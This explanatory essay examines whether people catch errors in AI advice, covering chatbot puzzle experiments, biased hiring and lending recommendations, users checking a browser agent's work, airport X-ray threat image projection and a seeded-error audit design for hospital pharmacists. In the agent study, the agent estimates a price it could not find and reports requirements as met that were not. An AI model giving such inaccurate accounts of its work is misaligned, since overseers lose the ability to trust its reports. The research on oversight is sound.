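The coloured light in the second Lahore trial seems to have prompted doctors to use knowledge they already had. Puzzles test this idea better because they need no medical training and their answers are undisputed. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

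In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 participants attempted 9,593 puzzles. For most puzzles, they could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants could question it as much as they liked or ignore it, and then typed their own answer.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, about a third of whom had no chatbot. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer, about 25 points more than people working alone, and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, about 14 points less (15 in the abstract). These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot.

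People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77%, against 65% for those without it. Across right and wrong answers combined, the chatbot raised their accuracy by only about five points. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong answers from it.

### How often people followed wrong answers

Accounts of these experiments give two rates for following wrong answers, about 80% and 73.2%. In the first experiment, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time. The same rate pooled over all three experiments and a small extra online sample was 73.2%.

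Orland, in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports that people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time, but omits that this figure covers only cases where they had consulted the chatbot. In the first experiment, participants gave the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles for which it had one ready.

In the pooled data, participants rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but wrote down another wrong answer in 7.1%. Their catch rate is therefore about 27% if any rejection counts, and 20% if a catch also requires the right answer.

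In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. They could tell the two apart only slightly (d′ ≈ 0.6) and were very reluctant to reject any answer (c ≈ 1.1).

Shaw and Nave call the adoption of AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and they count every case in which someone followed a wrong answer. This probably overstates how often it happened. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves, and participants working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already settled on a wrong answer and asked the chatbot to confirm it would count as surrendering, although the advice had not changed her mind. The experiments did not record what participants thought before they consulted the chatbot, so the comparison with people working alone is better evidence of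 the advice's effect.

### Deadlines, bonuses and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, and 46.9% of people with unlimited time solved it, compared with 32.6% of those with the deadline.

Correct advice was more valuable under a deadline. Among people with a deadline, those who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, while those who consulted it once or never solved about 34%. When it was wrong, the frequent users solved only 12.1%.

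People who consulted the chatbot under the deadline followed 67.4% of its right answers and 72.3% of its wrong ones. Goldman's ratio of these two rates is slightly below 1, so their acceptance of an answer was no evidence that it was right. Late answers counted as wrong, which may have distorted the rates. Without a deadline, people followed 80.3% of right answers and 74.6% of wrong ones, which is still a small difference. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the deadline had made people less selective.

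The third experiment tested whether people would catch more errors if they had a reason to try. Of its 450 participants, 238 received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The others received no such rewards or feedback. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rejection rates.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
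|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected, among those consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers rejected, among those consulted | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The catch rate more than doubled, and people rejected fewer right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The feedback must have shown many of them that the chatbot made mistakes, but suspicion alone would have led them to reject more right answers.

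### Lacking the ability and not using it

A person may miss an AI adviser's error because she lacks the ability to catch it, or because she has the ability but still misses it. Her catch rate does not distinguish between the two. Training helps mainly when she lacks the ability. When she has it, her employer should look at her workload and at what she gains by checking.

A tester can distinguish people who lack the ability to catch errors from those who have it but don't use it by changing something that gives no help with the task itself, such as offering a 20-cent bonus and telling people when an answer is incorrect. Neither change teaches arithmetic, so if people then catch more errors, most of the additional catches must come from ability they already had.

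According to the table, participants without the bonus solved 307 of every 1,000 puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, and failed the other 693. The group with the bonus and feedback would have solved 642 of 1,000 alone, and random assignment should have made the two groups about equally able. We can therefore estimate that, under better conditions, participants without the bonus could have solved at least 335 of the 693 puzzles they failed, or about half.

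Those 335 failures have two sources. Without the bonus, people solved 424 puzzles per 1,000 when they worked alone, so the wrong advice accounts for 117 of the failures. The other 218 come from low effort, which people also showed when they had no chatbot. A low catch rate in an experiment with nothing at stake may therefore reflect how hard people try on unpaid puzzles more than the effect of AI. The remaining 358 failures may reflect a lack of ability, or 20 cents may have been too little to make people try their hardest.

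One weakness of this estimate is that the feedback may have taught people a little about how to solve the puzzles. Someone who learns that her easy first answer was wrong may start looking for a trick in the next one. Shaw and Nave also gave the bonus and the feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

Participants with the bonus and feedback solved 64.2% of puzzles alone and 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a loss of about 19 points, compared with about 12 for the others. This motivated group caught twice as many errors, but wrong advice lowered their success rate at least as much because they would have solved more puzzles without it. A higher catch rate therefore doesn't prove that an adviser has become less harmful when it errs.

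Differences between people fit the idea that both ability and willingness matter. In the pooled results, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had 63% lower odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. The odds were 54% lower for people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, neither trait predicted who followed the chatbot in the second experiment. Trust in AI had a stronger and more consistent association, with higher trust linked to more than four times the odds. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting the chatbot because they had just relied on it.

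### Recommendations that serve the wrong aim

The bonus worked because it rewarded the right answer. Paying people for results can have the opposite effect when the advice has the wrong aim, for example by counting an applicant's sex against her.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied such recommendations. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding numbers and had decided how much of an investment to pay back to a lender. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

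A third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had a "generic" AI system that used each applicant's gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers warned people with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic. These people were in the same position as the head teacher with the two applicants, except that the researchers had pointed out the weights to them.

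No single choice in this experiment counts as a catch or a miss, since the man in a given pair may well be the better applicant. The bias appears only over many choices. In the conference paper on the experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, measure it with a regression of the form

P(choose applicant 1) = a + b₁·ΔWoman + b₂·ΔItalian + b₃·ΔEducation + …

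ΔWoman is 1 if only the first applicant is a woman, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if they are of the same sex. The coefficient b₁ measures how being a woman rather than a man changes an applicant's chances, with everything else equal. Professionals without AI favoured women, as b₁ was positive. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a bias against women with the generic system, which also led to discrimination against Italians.

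This happened even though people followed the advice loosely. When the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), which ran the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", whereas its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow either system. Both descriptions fit, because the professionals rejected a great deal of advice but did not reject more of it when it was unfair. Someone who only counted their overrides would therefore have thought they were judging independently.

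The reason they did not favour the fair system is less clear. They later rated the two systems as equally fair, which may mean that the warning made little impression or that they thought using gender was legitimate. Their pay also gave them no reason to object. Most would have earned more by always following either system than by making their own choices, and the generic system was more accurate, at about 92% against 85%. In interviews, 13 of the participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override. Participants seem to have had the information and the power to reject unfair advice, but not the aim of doing so, which is a different failing from not using arithmetic in the puzzles.

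The Joint Research Centre's experiment had no correct answers for judging fairness, but experimenters can create them by making the applicants equal. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington experiment in which people picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants chose first without AI, then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Race was the only relevant difference among the four, so any consistent preference for one group was an error. Participants' choices followed the bias in the recommendations.

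Human involvement does not always fail in this way. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, found that human recruiters produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than an AI system's, and that recruiters and AI together produced the fairest lists. These recruiters could look through the AI's suggestions and then search for more candidates themselves, whereas the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could only choose between two applicants.

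### Checking an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, any of which may go wrong, so the person who receives the result has to decide how far back to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The errors were the agent's own and had not been planted.

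In the first study, people used the agent for three tasks and could step in at any time. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Three people noticed the error, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website, which was a reason to check its answer, but decided to trust it anyway.

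The researchers then tried three ways of summarising what the agent had done. People recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. They tested each design on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Many who accepted a wrong result said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process without the details where the mistakes occurred.

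The third study compared the agent's original display with a new one built around the checklist. Each person judged eight results, four with each display, and half of the eight were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful gain. The counts below are calculated from their reported averages.

| | Original display | New display |
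|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after a catch (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence after a miss (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The catch rate did not change. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false rejections. Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but they were much more confident when they missed one. They were more confident after a miss than after a catch, so asking them how confident they were would not have revealed the errors they missed. With 12 participants, these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence after a miss only just excludes it.

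The checklist may have encouraged the false confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand but based it on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. Participants who relied on the ticks were therefore not checking the work independently.

People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Omissions were especially hard to catch. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed because it had not scrolled down to a relevant section of the website, and the list of its steps showed no sign of the recipe it had missed. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Studying the display more closely would not have revealed such an error. She would have had to search the web herself, as many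 people in the third study did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may be why the two displays led to such similar accuracy. Several participants wanted an easier way to check because they would not go to that trouble in everyday life, where redoing the task would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

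## Planted threats in airport X-ray screening

The participants in these experiments had signed up for a study, and few were doing their own jobs. Airports, however, plant threats in screeners' everyday work. While screeners search X-ray images of passengers' bags, software adds stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs to a small share of the images. This technique is called *threat image projection*. According to Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, the psychologist Broadbent discussed similar suggestions for radar operators and industrial inspectors in 1964.

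For cabin bags, it works like this:

1. The software chooses a real bag at random and places a stored image of a prohibited item, the *insert*, somewhere in its X-ray image.
2. The screener looks at the combined image. If she suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button.
3. The system tells her immediately whether there was an insert. On some systems, a message also appears if she has missed one.
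4. If she found an insert, she examines the same bag again without it, because the bag could still hold a real weapon. If there was no insert, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.
5. The system records a hit or a miss. The screener's score is her hit rate, the share of inserts she found.

Planted threats test how well screeners search images rather than how well they judge advice. The software makes no recommendation, so a screener who misses an inserted gun has not deferred to anyone. Her hit rate resembles the rate at which people catch an adviser's mistakes only because someone who knew the right answer planted the target.

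Planting threats in airport X-ray images is still the best-studied audit that plants errors in people's ordinary work. Many countries require airports to do it, so there are records of a very large number of responses. Airports also send people through checkpoints with hidden weapons, which gives researchers an independent check on screeners' scores. Under EU rules, screeners who score too low need more training, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their results.

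### How many inserts a score needs

The largest analysis is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. It covers 728 screeners' 1,199,838 responses to inserts at one European airport from July 2015 to June 2019. The software put inserts in 2.9% of bags. The average screener saw 345 inserts in half a year, which implies a total of roughly 12,000 images.

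Some inserts are much harder to find than others, and the software chooses them at random, so a screener's score depends partly on luck. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = variance of true hit rates ÷ variance of observed hit rates.

Nobody can observe the true hit rates, so Buser and colleagues randomly split each screener's responses into two halves and calculated how strongly the two scores correlated across screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. If screeners' scores differed only by luck, the two halves would not correlate.

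A longer test is more reliable because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

r₂ = k·r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1)·r₁].

The Spearman-Brown formula's predictions closely matched the reliabilities that Buser and colleagues measured. About 100 inserts per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 in the periods when the average hit rate was below 90%. Doubling the number to 200 (k = 2) gives a predicted reliability of 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82. Reaching 0.9 would take almost 390 inserts.

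Buser and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.7 good enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the screener. Higher reliability matters in that case because chance can affect who is retrained. A screener who finds 80% of planted threats in the long run will usually score between 72% and 88% on 100 of them. If the airport retrained everyone who scored below 75%, she would have to retrain about one time in eleven through bad luck.

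An easy test also needs more inserts to be reliable. A reliability of 0.7 required 93 inserts in the first half-year and 189 in the last. More were needed because the average hit rate had risen above 90%. Screeners therefore differed less from each other, and luck accounted for more of the remaining differences, even though the scores were no noisier. A reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 inserts in the last half-year, more than any screener saw in that period. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest inserts when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

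Controlling how difficult the images are may help too. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared screeners' scores on odd and even days. For 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. For 74 checked-baggage screeners, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. The checked-baggage screeners had harder images, and the software showed them complete, prepared pictures of bags, so a given bomb always appeared in the same position among the same objects. Airports can do this with checked baggage because the screeners don't see the suitcases themselves.

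Half of those prepared bags were harmless, so the airport also learned how often each screener raised a false alarm. Cabin systems can't measure this properly because they count every bag a screener stops when there is no insert, and she may have stopped it for a real knife or a large bottle of water. Buser and colleagues had only aggregate counts of this kind, so they could not separate sensitivity from response bias.

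Hofer and Schwaninger found that individual cabin screeners stopped between 0% and 19% of bags with no planted threat, so some of the differences in their hit rates probably reflect how readily they stopped bags rather than how well they spotted threats.

### Whether good scores go with finding real weapons

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting inserts. To check this, Buser and colleagues used covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. (They report 1,184 tests in the abstract but 1,194 in one part of the methods.)

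Each increase of one standard deviation in a screener's insert score raised the odds of passing a covert test by nearly half. The text gives an odds ratio of 1.48, and the detailed results give 1.46. If a screener with an average insert score finds 79% of the hidden items, one who scores one standard deviation higher would find about 85%, and one who scores one standard deviation lower would find about 72%.

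The difficulty of the bag mattered more. Screeners' odds of passing the most complex covert tests were about an eighth of their odds of passing the simplest, so a single failed test is weak evidence that a screener is bad at the job.

The scores included inserts from the six months before and the six months after each covert test, so the result is also not strictly a forecast. Scores based on 100 inserts might predict less well, since the average screener in this analysis had seen 1,072.

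In an earlier study, *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (2018), Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe mainly tested whether a tablet-based X-ray simulator could predict how well US officers performed at work. According to Buser and colleagues, Mitroff's team also found a correlation of 0.31 between insert scores and covert tests in one data set but none in another, and concluded that the validity of insert scores was unclear. When they presented the study in 2017, Mitroff and colleagues disclosed that two of these three researchers co-owned a company that aims to predict and assess performance in aviation security, which gave those two a commercial interest in the question.

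The scores may still have been useful despite the missing correlation. A covert test ends in a pass or a fail, and each screener at the European airport had only two or three tests over four years. With so few tests, chance could easily hide a difference of six or seven percentage points between screeners. The newer study is better evidence because it had far more data and accounted for the difficulty of each test, though it covers only one airport.

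Even there, screeners found a larger share of inserts than of real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would find 90% of real weapons. Scores are more useful for comparing screeners with each other or following one group over time.

### Recognisable inserts

One reason for the gap may be that some inserts look unrealistic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) first asked nine screeners what they had noticed at work. Several described items in impossible positions, such as one that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others mentioned implausible placements, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. None had noticed a telltale sound or delay from the computer.

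Another 51 screeners then rated 600 images that contained inserts. They judged that 24% of inserts had a visible flaw, or *artifact*, 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, and 34% had at least one of these problems. The figure was 65% for inserts on loose items in trays but only 8% for those inside bags.

This does not mean that screeners recognise a third of inserts at work, because the raters knew that every image had an insert, could press a button to see where it was, and had spent an hour learning about artifacts. When asked whether an image looked artificial, they said it did for only 14% of images. However, ratings cannot reveal cues that people use unknowingly.

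If some screeners can recognise inserts, their scores can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose Fatima finds 78% of real weapons and cannot recognise inserts, so she also scores 78%. Greta finds only 70% of real weapons, but she can spot a third of the inserts by their odd position. She gets all of those right and 70% of the rest, so she scores 80%. The airport would then send Fatima for training before Greta.

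Greta may also become worse at her real job. If she gets good scores by looking for objects that float or overlap impossibly, she has less reason to search for well-hidden weapons. The feedback reinforces this habit by confirming each time that the odd-looking object was an insert.

A screener's score might also rise because she remembers weapons she has seen before. The European airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with every weapon shown from four angles, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Assuming the libraries had no weapons in common, a screener with an average workload would have seen a weapon five or six times if it stayed in use for all four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in hit rates came from familiarity and how much from better screening.

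The covert tests suggest that screeners were not relying mainly on these shortcuts, which would not have helped them find a real item. But some of the differences between colleagues' scores may come from experience with the software, and that matters for someone about to lose pay over a score.

Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest placing more inserts inside bags, particularly cluttered ones where other objects overlap the inserts. These inserts looked more realistic and are generally harder to find. The researchers would still keep some inserts in the trays, because screeners who never saw one there might stop looking. Newer scanners produce three-dimensional images, and Wang, Megherbi and Breckon describe extending the technique to such images as a significant challenge in *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

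### Rare targets

Airports use planted threats both to measure performance and to keep officers "focused and attentive", as the US Transportation Security Administration put it on its web page *Threat Image Projection*. The second purpose matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), and most screeners will probably never see a real bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute the effect to a shift in response bias.

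Inserts counteract this by making targets more common, typically appearing in 1% to 4% of bags. If, hypothetically, one bag in a million held a real weapon, inserts at the European airport would have outnumbered real weapons 29,000 to one. Screeners who can't tell inserts from real weapons have to look for both.

The test therefore changes the vigilance it measures. The hit rate shows how well screeners search when the airport keeps planting targets and telling them which ones they found or missed. If the airport switched the software off, the same screeners would probably find a smaller share of real weapons. This isn't a problem if the airport leaves the software on all year, but a hospital that planted errors in AI advice for only a month would probably overestimate how well its doctors catch errors the rest of the time. The same effect complicates regulators' proposals to copy the method.

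The benefit also depends on the planted images looking real. If screeners can tell which images are planted, real-looking weapons remain as rare as before, and screeners have no more reason to expect one.

When inserts are so frequent that almost every threat turns out to be artificial, a screener may treat the message that there was no insert as a sign that the bag is safe. That message should worry her more, because whatever she saw is really in the bag. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend that airports continue covert tests, which remind screeners that a threat can be real and also cover hand searches.

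### When a machine has checked the bag first

The scanners in the European study did not detect explosives automatically, but many newer ones draw a red frame around anything that might be a bomb. A frame is advice to stop the bag, and its absence suggests that the bag contains no explosives, so a screener using one of these scanners does have an adviser.

Few of the experiments with such aids test omission errors. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) gave some of their 30 screeners an aid that sometimes raised a false alarm or marked the wrong object. But the aid always flagged bags that contained a weapon, so the experiment could not test whether screeners would find a weapon when the aid gave no alarm.

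Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, did include such failures. In a simulation, 98 professional screeners had up to 15 seconds to judge each image. The targets were bombs, guns and knives inside laptops and other electrical devices. One group saw the devices in separate trays without an aid, a second saw them in trays with an aid, and a third saw them inside bags with the aid. The aid put frames on 12 of the 16 bombs and on 34 harmless images. Huegli and colleagues had told the screeners how often it was right.

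The table restates their results as catches and false rejections.

| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms that screeners rejected (catches) | 87% | 92% |
| True alarms that screeners rejected (false rejections) | 42% | 54% |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners found (catches) | 40% | 18% |
| Unmarked harmless images that screeners stopped (false rejections) | 9% | 3% |

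Screeners missed 60% of the unmarked bombs in trays and 82% of those inside bags. Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners relied too much on the aid when it marked nothing. This may be true, but the misses alone don't show it. With devices in trays, screeners with the aid found only about half of all the bombs, and those without it found fewer. Screeners without the aid might therefore have missed close to 60% of these four too. No group without an aid saw devices inside bags, so there is no baseline for the 82%.

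The last two rows also suggest that packing the devices inside bags mainly made screeners less willing to stop an unmarked image. Calculated from these averages, d′ is about 1.1 for trays and 1.0 for bags, while c rises from 0.8 to 1.4. These figures are rough because there were only four unmarked bombs per group. An airport could get better estimates by inserting the same bombs into real bags, sometimes with the aid switched on but silent and sometimes with it switched off.

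The screeners overruled about half of the aid's correct alarms, so they were not just following it. They were also much more likely to accept a true alarm than a false one, which shows that they judged the images for themselves. But they missed more bombs than the aid would have missed alone. The aid would have found 75%, while screeners using it found about 50% when devices were in trays and 40% when devices were inside bags. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend that every bag the aid marks go to a further search, without letting the screener clear it from the image alone.

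## How to run a seeded-error audit of people who use AI advice

Airports can insert images of guns into X-ray scans without endangering anyone, because the guns exist only on the screen. But if a hospital plants a wrong dose in an AI system's advice and the pharmacist approves it, a patient could receive that dose unless someone steps in. An audit of AI advice can therefore use most of the airports' method, but it needs a dependable way to stop the errors that people miss. Hunter and colleagues call this kind of exercise a *reliance drill* and use healthcare as their main example.

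Suppose that Clara's hospital wants to know whether its pharmacists still judge the doses that an AI system recommends.

### Preparing the answers and the errors

The hospital first prepares an answer key. Two experienced pharmacists who are not taking part in the audit work out the right dose for each chosen patient from the chart, without seeing the AI's recommendation. A third settles disagreements, and the hospital drops any case on which competent pharmacists still differ.

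The recommendations that the hospital doesn't alter need checking too. If the system itself gets 2% of doses wrong, 1,000 unaltered recommendations will include about 20 errors. A pharmacist who rejected only those 20 would appear to have a false rejection rate of 2%, although every rejection was right. Checking 1,000 doses by hand takes a lot of work, so the panel can check the ones that pharmacists reject, mixed with a random sample of those they accept. Mixing them keeps the panel from knowing which doses a colleague rejected.

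Next, the hospital chooses which errors to plant. The system's past mistakes are the best guide, because the audit is meant to show how people handle those. The planted errors should include omissions, such as a missing warning about kidney function, as well as wrong numbers. The hospital can try the errors on a few pharmacists elsewhere and discard any that all or none of them notice, since those would not reveal differences between people.

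*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026), which sets out a protocol for testing how well chatbots judge chemistry results, has a useful rule for making the errors, which is to change exactly one fact in a verified case. If the tone or length changes as well, the tester can't tell which change the reader reacted to. The rule is hard to follow, and in Lavinda's own pilot, three of the five altered cases changed something else too, for instance by adding a statement about purity.

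With AI advice, the tester also has to decide whether to change the explanation to match the planted error. If she changes 5 mg to 50 mg but the explanation still supports 5 mg, a pharmacist could catch the error by proofreading. To test clinical judgment, she has to make the explanation support the error too, as Hunter and colleagues did when they told GPT-4o Mini to argue for the wrong diagnosis. She can then show colleagues altered and unaltered recommendations, without the patients' charts, and ask which ones look altered. If they do much better than chance, either the altered texts contain a cue or the doses are absurd for any patient.

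### Planting errors without harming patients

Software should choose at random which recommendations to alter. If it alters each one with a probability of 2.9%, the rate at the European airport, a pharmacist who reviews 20 a day will see no planted errors on more than half of her days, and three or more on about one day in fifty. She cannot predict today's errors from yesterday's. If every shift had exactly one planted error, she could relax once she had found it. Most of the advice she sees should still be correct and unaltered, as it is in ordinary work.

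The audit should exclude some patients, such as anyone who needs a drug within minutes, because even an error that the pharmacist catches delays the drug while she corrects it.

For the remaining cases, the software keeps the original recommendation and lists the altered one in a register that pharmacists cannot see. When someone approves an altered dose, the software blocks the order before it reaches the ward and substitutes the dose from the answer key. This has to happen automatically because a tester watching for missed errors, like the pharmacists, will eventually miss one. If the register goes offline, the software should stop planting errors and hold any order that it cannot check.

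After a pharmacist rejects a planted error, she still needs to see the real recommendation, just as an airport screener looks at the same bag again without the planted image. She may also act on the altered advice before she formally accepts or rejects it, for example by phoning the ward or copying the dose into the patient's notes. The altered advice should therefore appear only on her review screen, and someone who knows which errors are planted should be on call.

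The hospital could avoid most of these dangers by adding invented patients to the queue. Making them convincing takes work, because a pharmacist who opens a record with no previous admissions or blood tests may realise the case is a test. But the extra work seems worth it for drugs with which a single wrong dose could kill.

When the pharmacist misses a seeded error, the software can tell her at once or correct the dose without telling her. Telling her at once is more open and teaches her something, but it also makes her more alert, as the students in the Berlin simulation became after one silent fault. Correcting the dose without telling her keeps conditions closer to ordinary work, but a patient's notes may then show a dose she does not remember approving, so the hospital would have to explain the discrepancy soon afterwards.

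### Scoring the decisions

The hospital should decide in advance what counts as catching an error. Lavinda recommends giving each response one of five codes: correct detection, correct acceptance, wrong acceptance, wrong rejection, or indeterminate. The last code covers ambiguous responses, such as when a pharmacist approves a dose but adds "please monitor closely", which might reflect a half-formed doubt or just habit.

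An audit should score whether people correct an error separately from whether they notice it. In one of Lavinda's cases, ChatGPT eventually identified that a quantity was in the wrong units but kept a conclusion that depended on the wrong units. A pharmacist could notice that a dose is too high and replace it with one that is still too high. The people coding the decisions should not know who made them, a precaution that Lavinda's pilot lacked.

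Pharmacists should also give a short reason when they reject a dose. Otherwise someone who rejects a planted overdose because she dislikes the brand would get credit for noticing the overdose.

For the unaided baseline, the software can hide the recommendation for a random selection of patients and ask the pharmacist to work out the dose herself. The same people then supply both sets of results, so differences in skill cannot explain a gap between them. For tasks that are not urgent, the EDPS suggests another way to detect automation bias: asking people for their own decision before the system shows its output.

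The baseline detection rate can be surprisingly low. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three test papers to each of 607 *BMJ* reviewers. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. After the first paper, one group of reviewers had face-to-face training, another had a self-taught package, and a third had no training.

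On average, the reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training had only small effects. Automation bias cannot explain the misses, here or in the earlier *BMJ* study with eight planted errors, because no AI system wrote the papers. If one had, a catch rate of 30% would have looked like serious automation bias.

The results also show why an auditor should ask for reasons. Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. An auditor who looked only at verdicts would have credited everyone who recommended rejection with catching it, although up to 40% of them did not report it.

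The hospital still needs its own baseline, because these reviewers had a more complicated job than a pharmacist who checks one dose. They read long papers with many errors, and a reviewer who has found three fatal flaws has little reason to look for a fourth.

### Consent, debriefing and trust

Planting errors in secret means deceiving employees about their own work. A hospital can reduce the deception by announcing that some recommendations over the coming year will contain deliberate mistakes, without saying when. It can also tell staff that the software will stop any of these that they miss, and what will happen to the scores. Airport screeners similarly know that some of the guns on their screens are not real.

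A drawback of telling pharmacists to expect planted errors is that they will probably look harder, at least for the first few weeks. This is a reason to keep planting errors permanently, as airports do.

Patients have not agreed to the audit either. If the audit uses their real records, the main risks to them are delay and a failure of the block. An outside ethics committee is better placed to weigh those risks than the department that wants the results.

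At the debriefing, each pharmacist sees the planted errors she met and the reasoning behind the answer key. She should be able to dispute the key, since she may know something about a patient that the panel did not. The hospital can also take a few errors she missed and find out why by adapting the sequence of requests that Lavinda used on ChatGPT. Lavinda first asked it neutrally to evaluate a result, then told it that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what, and finally asked for a line-by-line check. ChatGPT detected three of the five deviations after the first request and the other two after the second.

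A pharmacist who finds the overdose after such a hint had the ability to catch it. One who still cannot find it when checking line by line probably needs training or better information about the patient. Missed errors also make good teaching material, and the EDPS recommends showing people examples of the system's failures.

The most awkward side effect is that planted errors can reduce trust in sound advice. Suppose again that the system gets 2% of doses wrong. Planting errors in 2.9% of recommendations raises the share of wrong advice that pharmacists see to about 4.8%. In the earlier example, checking every dose became worthwhile for Clara once 3.3% of doses, or one in thirty, were wrong. The audit pushes the error rate past that point, so a pharmacist who responds sensibly to the errors she sees will start checking every dose, and may continue after the audit ends.

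The audit might also lead a pharmacist to reject more correct doses. The hospital can reduce this effect by telling pharmacists, at the debriefing, how often the system made errors of its own. It should also compare false rejection rates before, during and after the audit. If they rise and stay high while the catch rate for natural errors does not improve, the audit has made the pharmacists more suspicious without improving their judgment.

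### Estimating the errors that everyone missed

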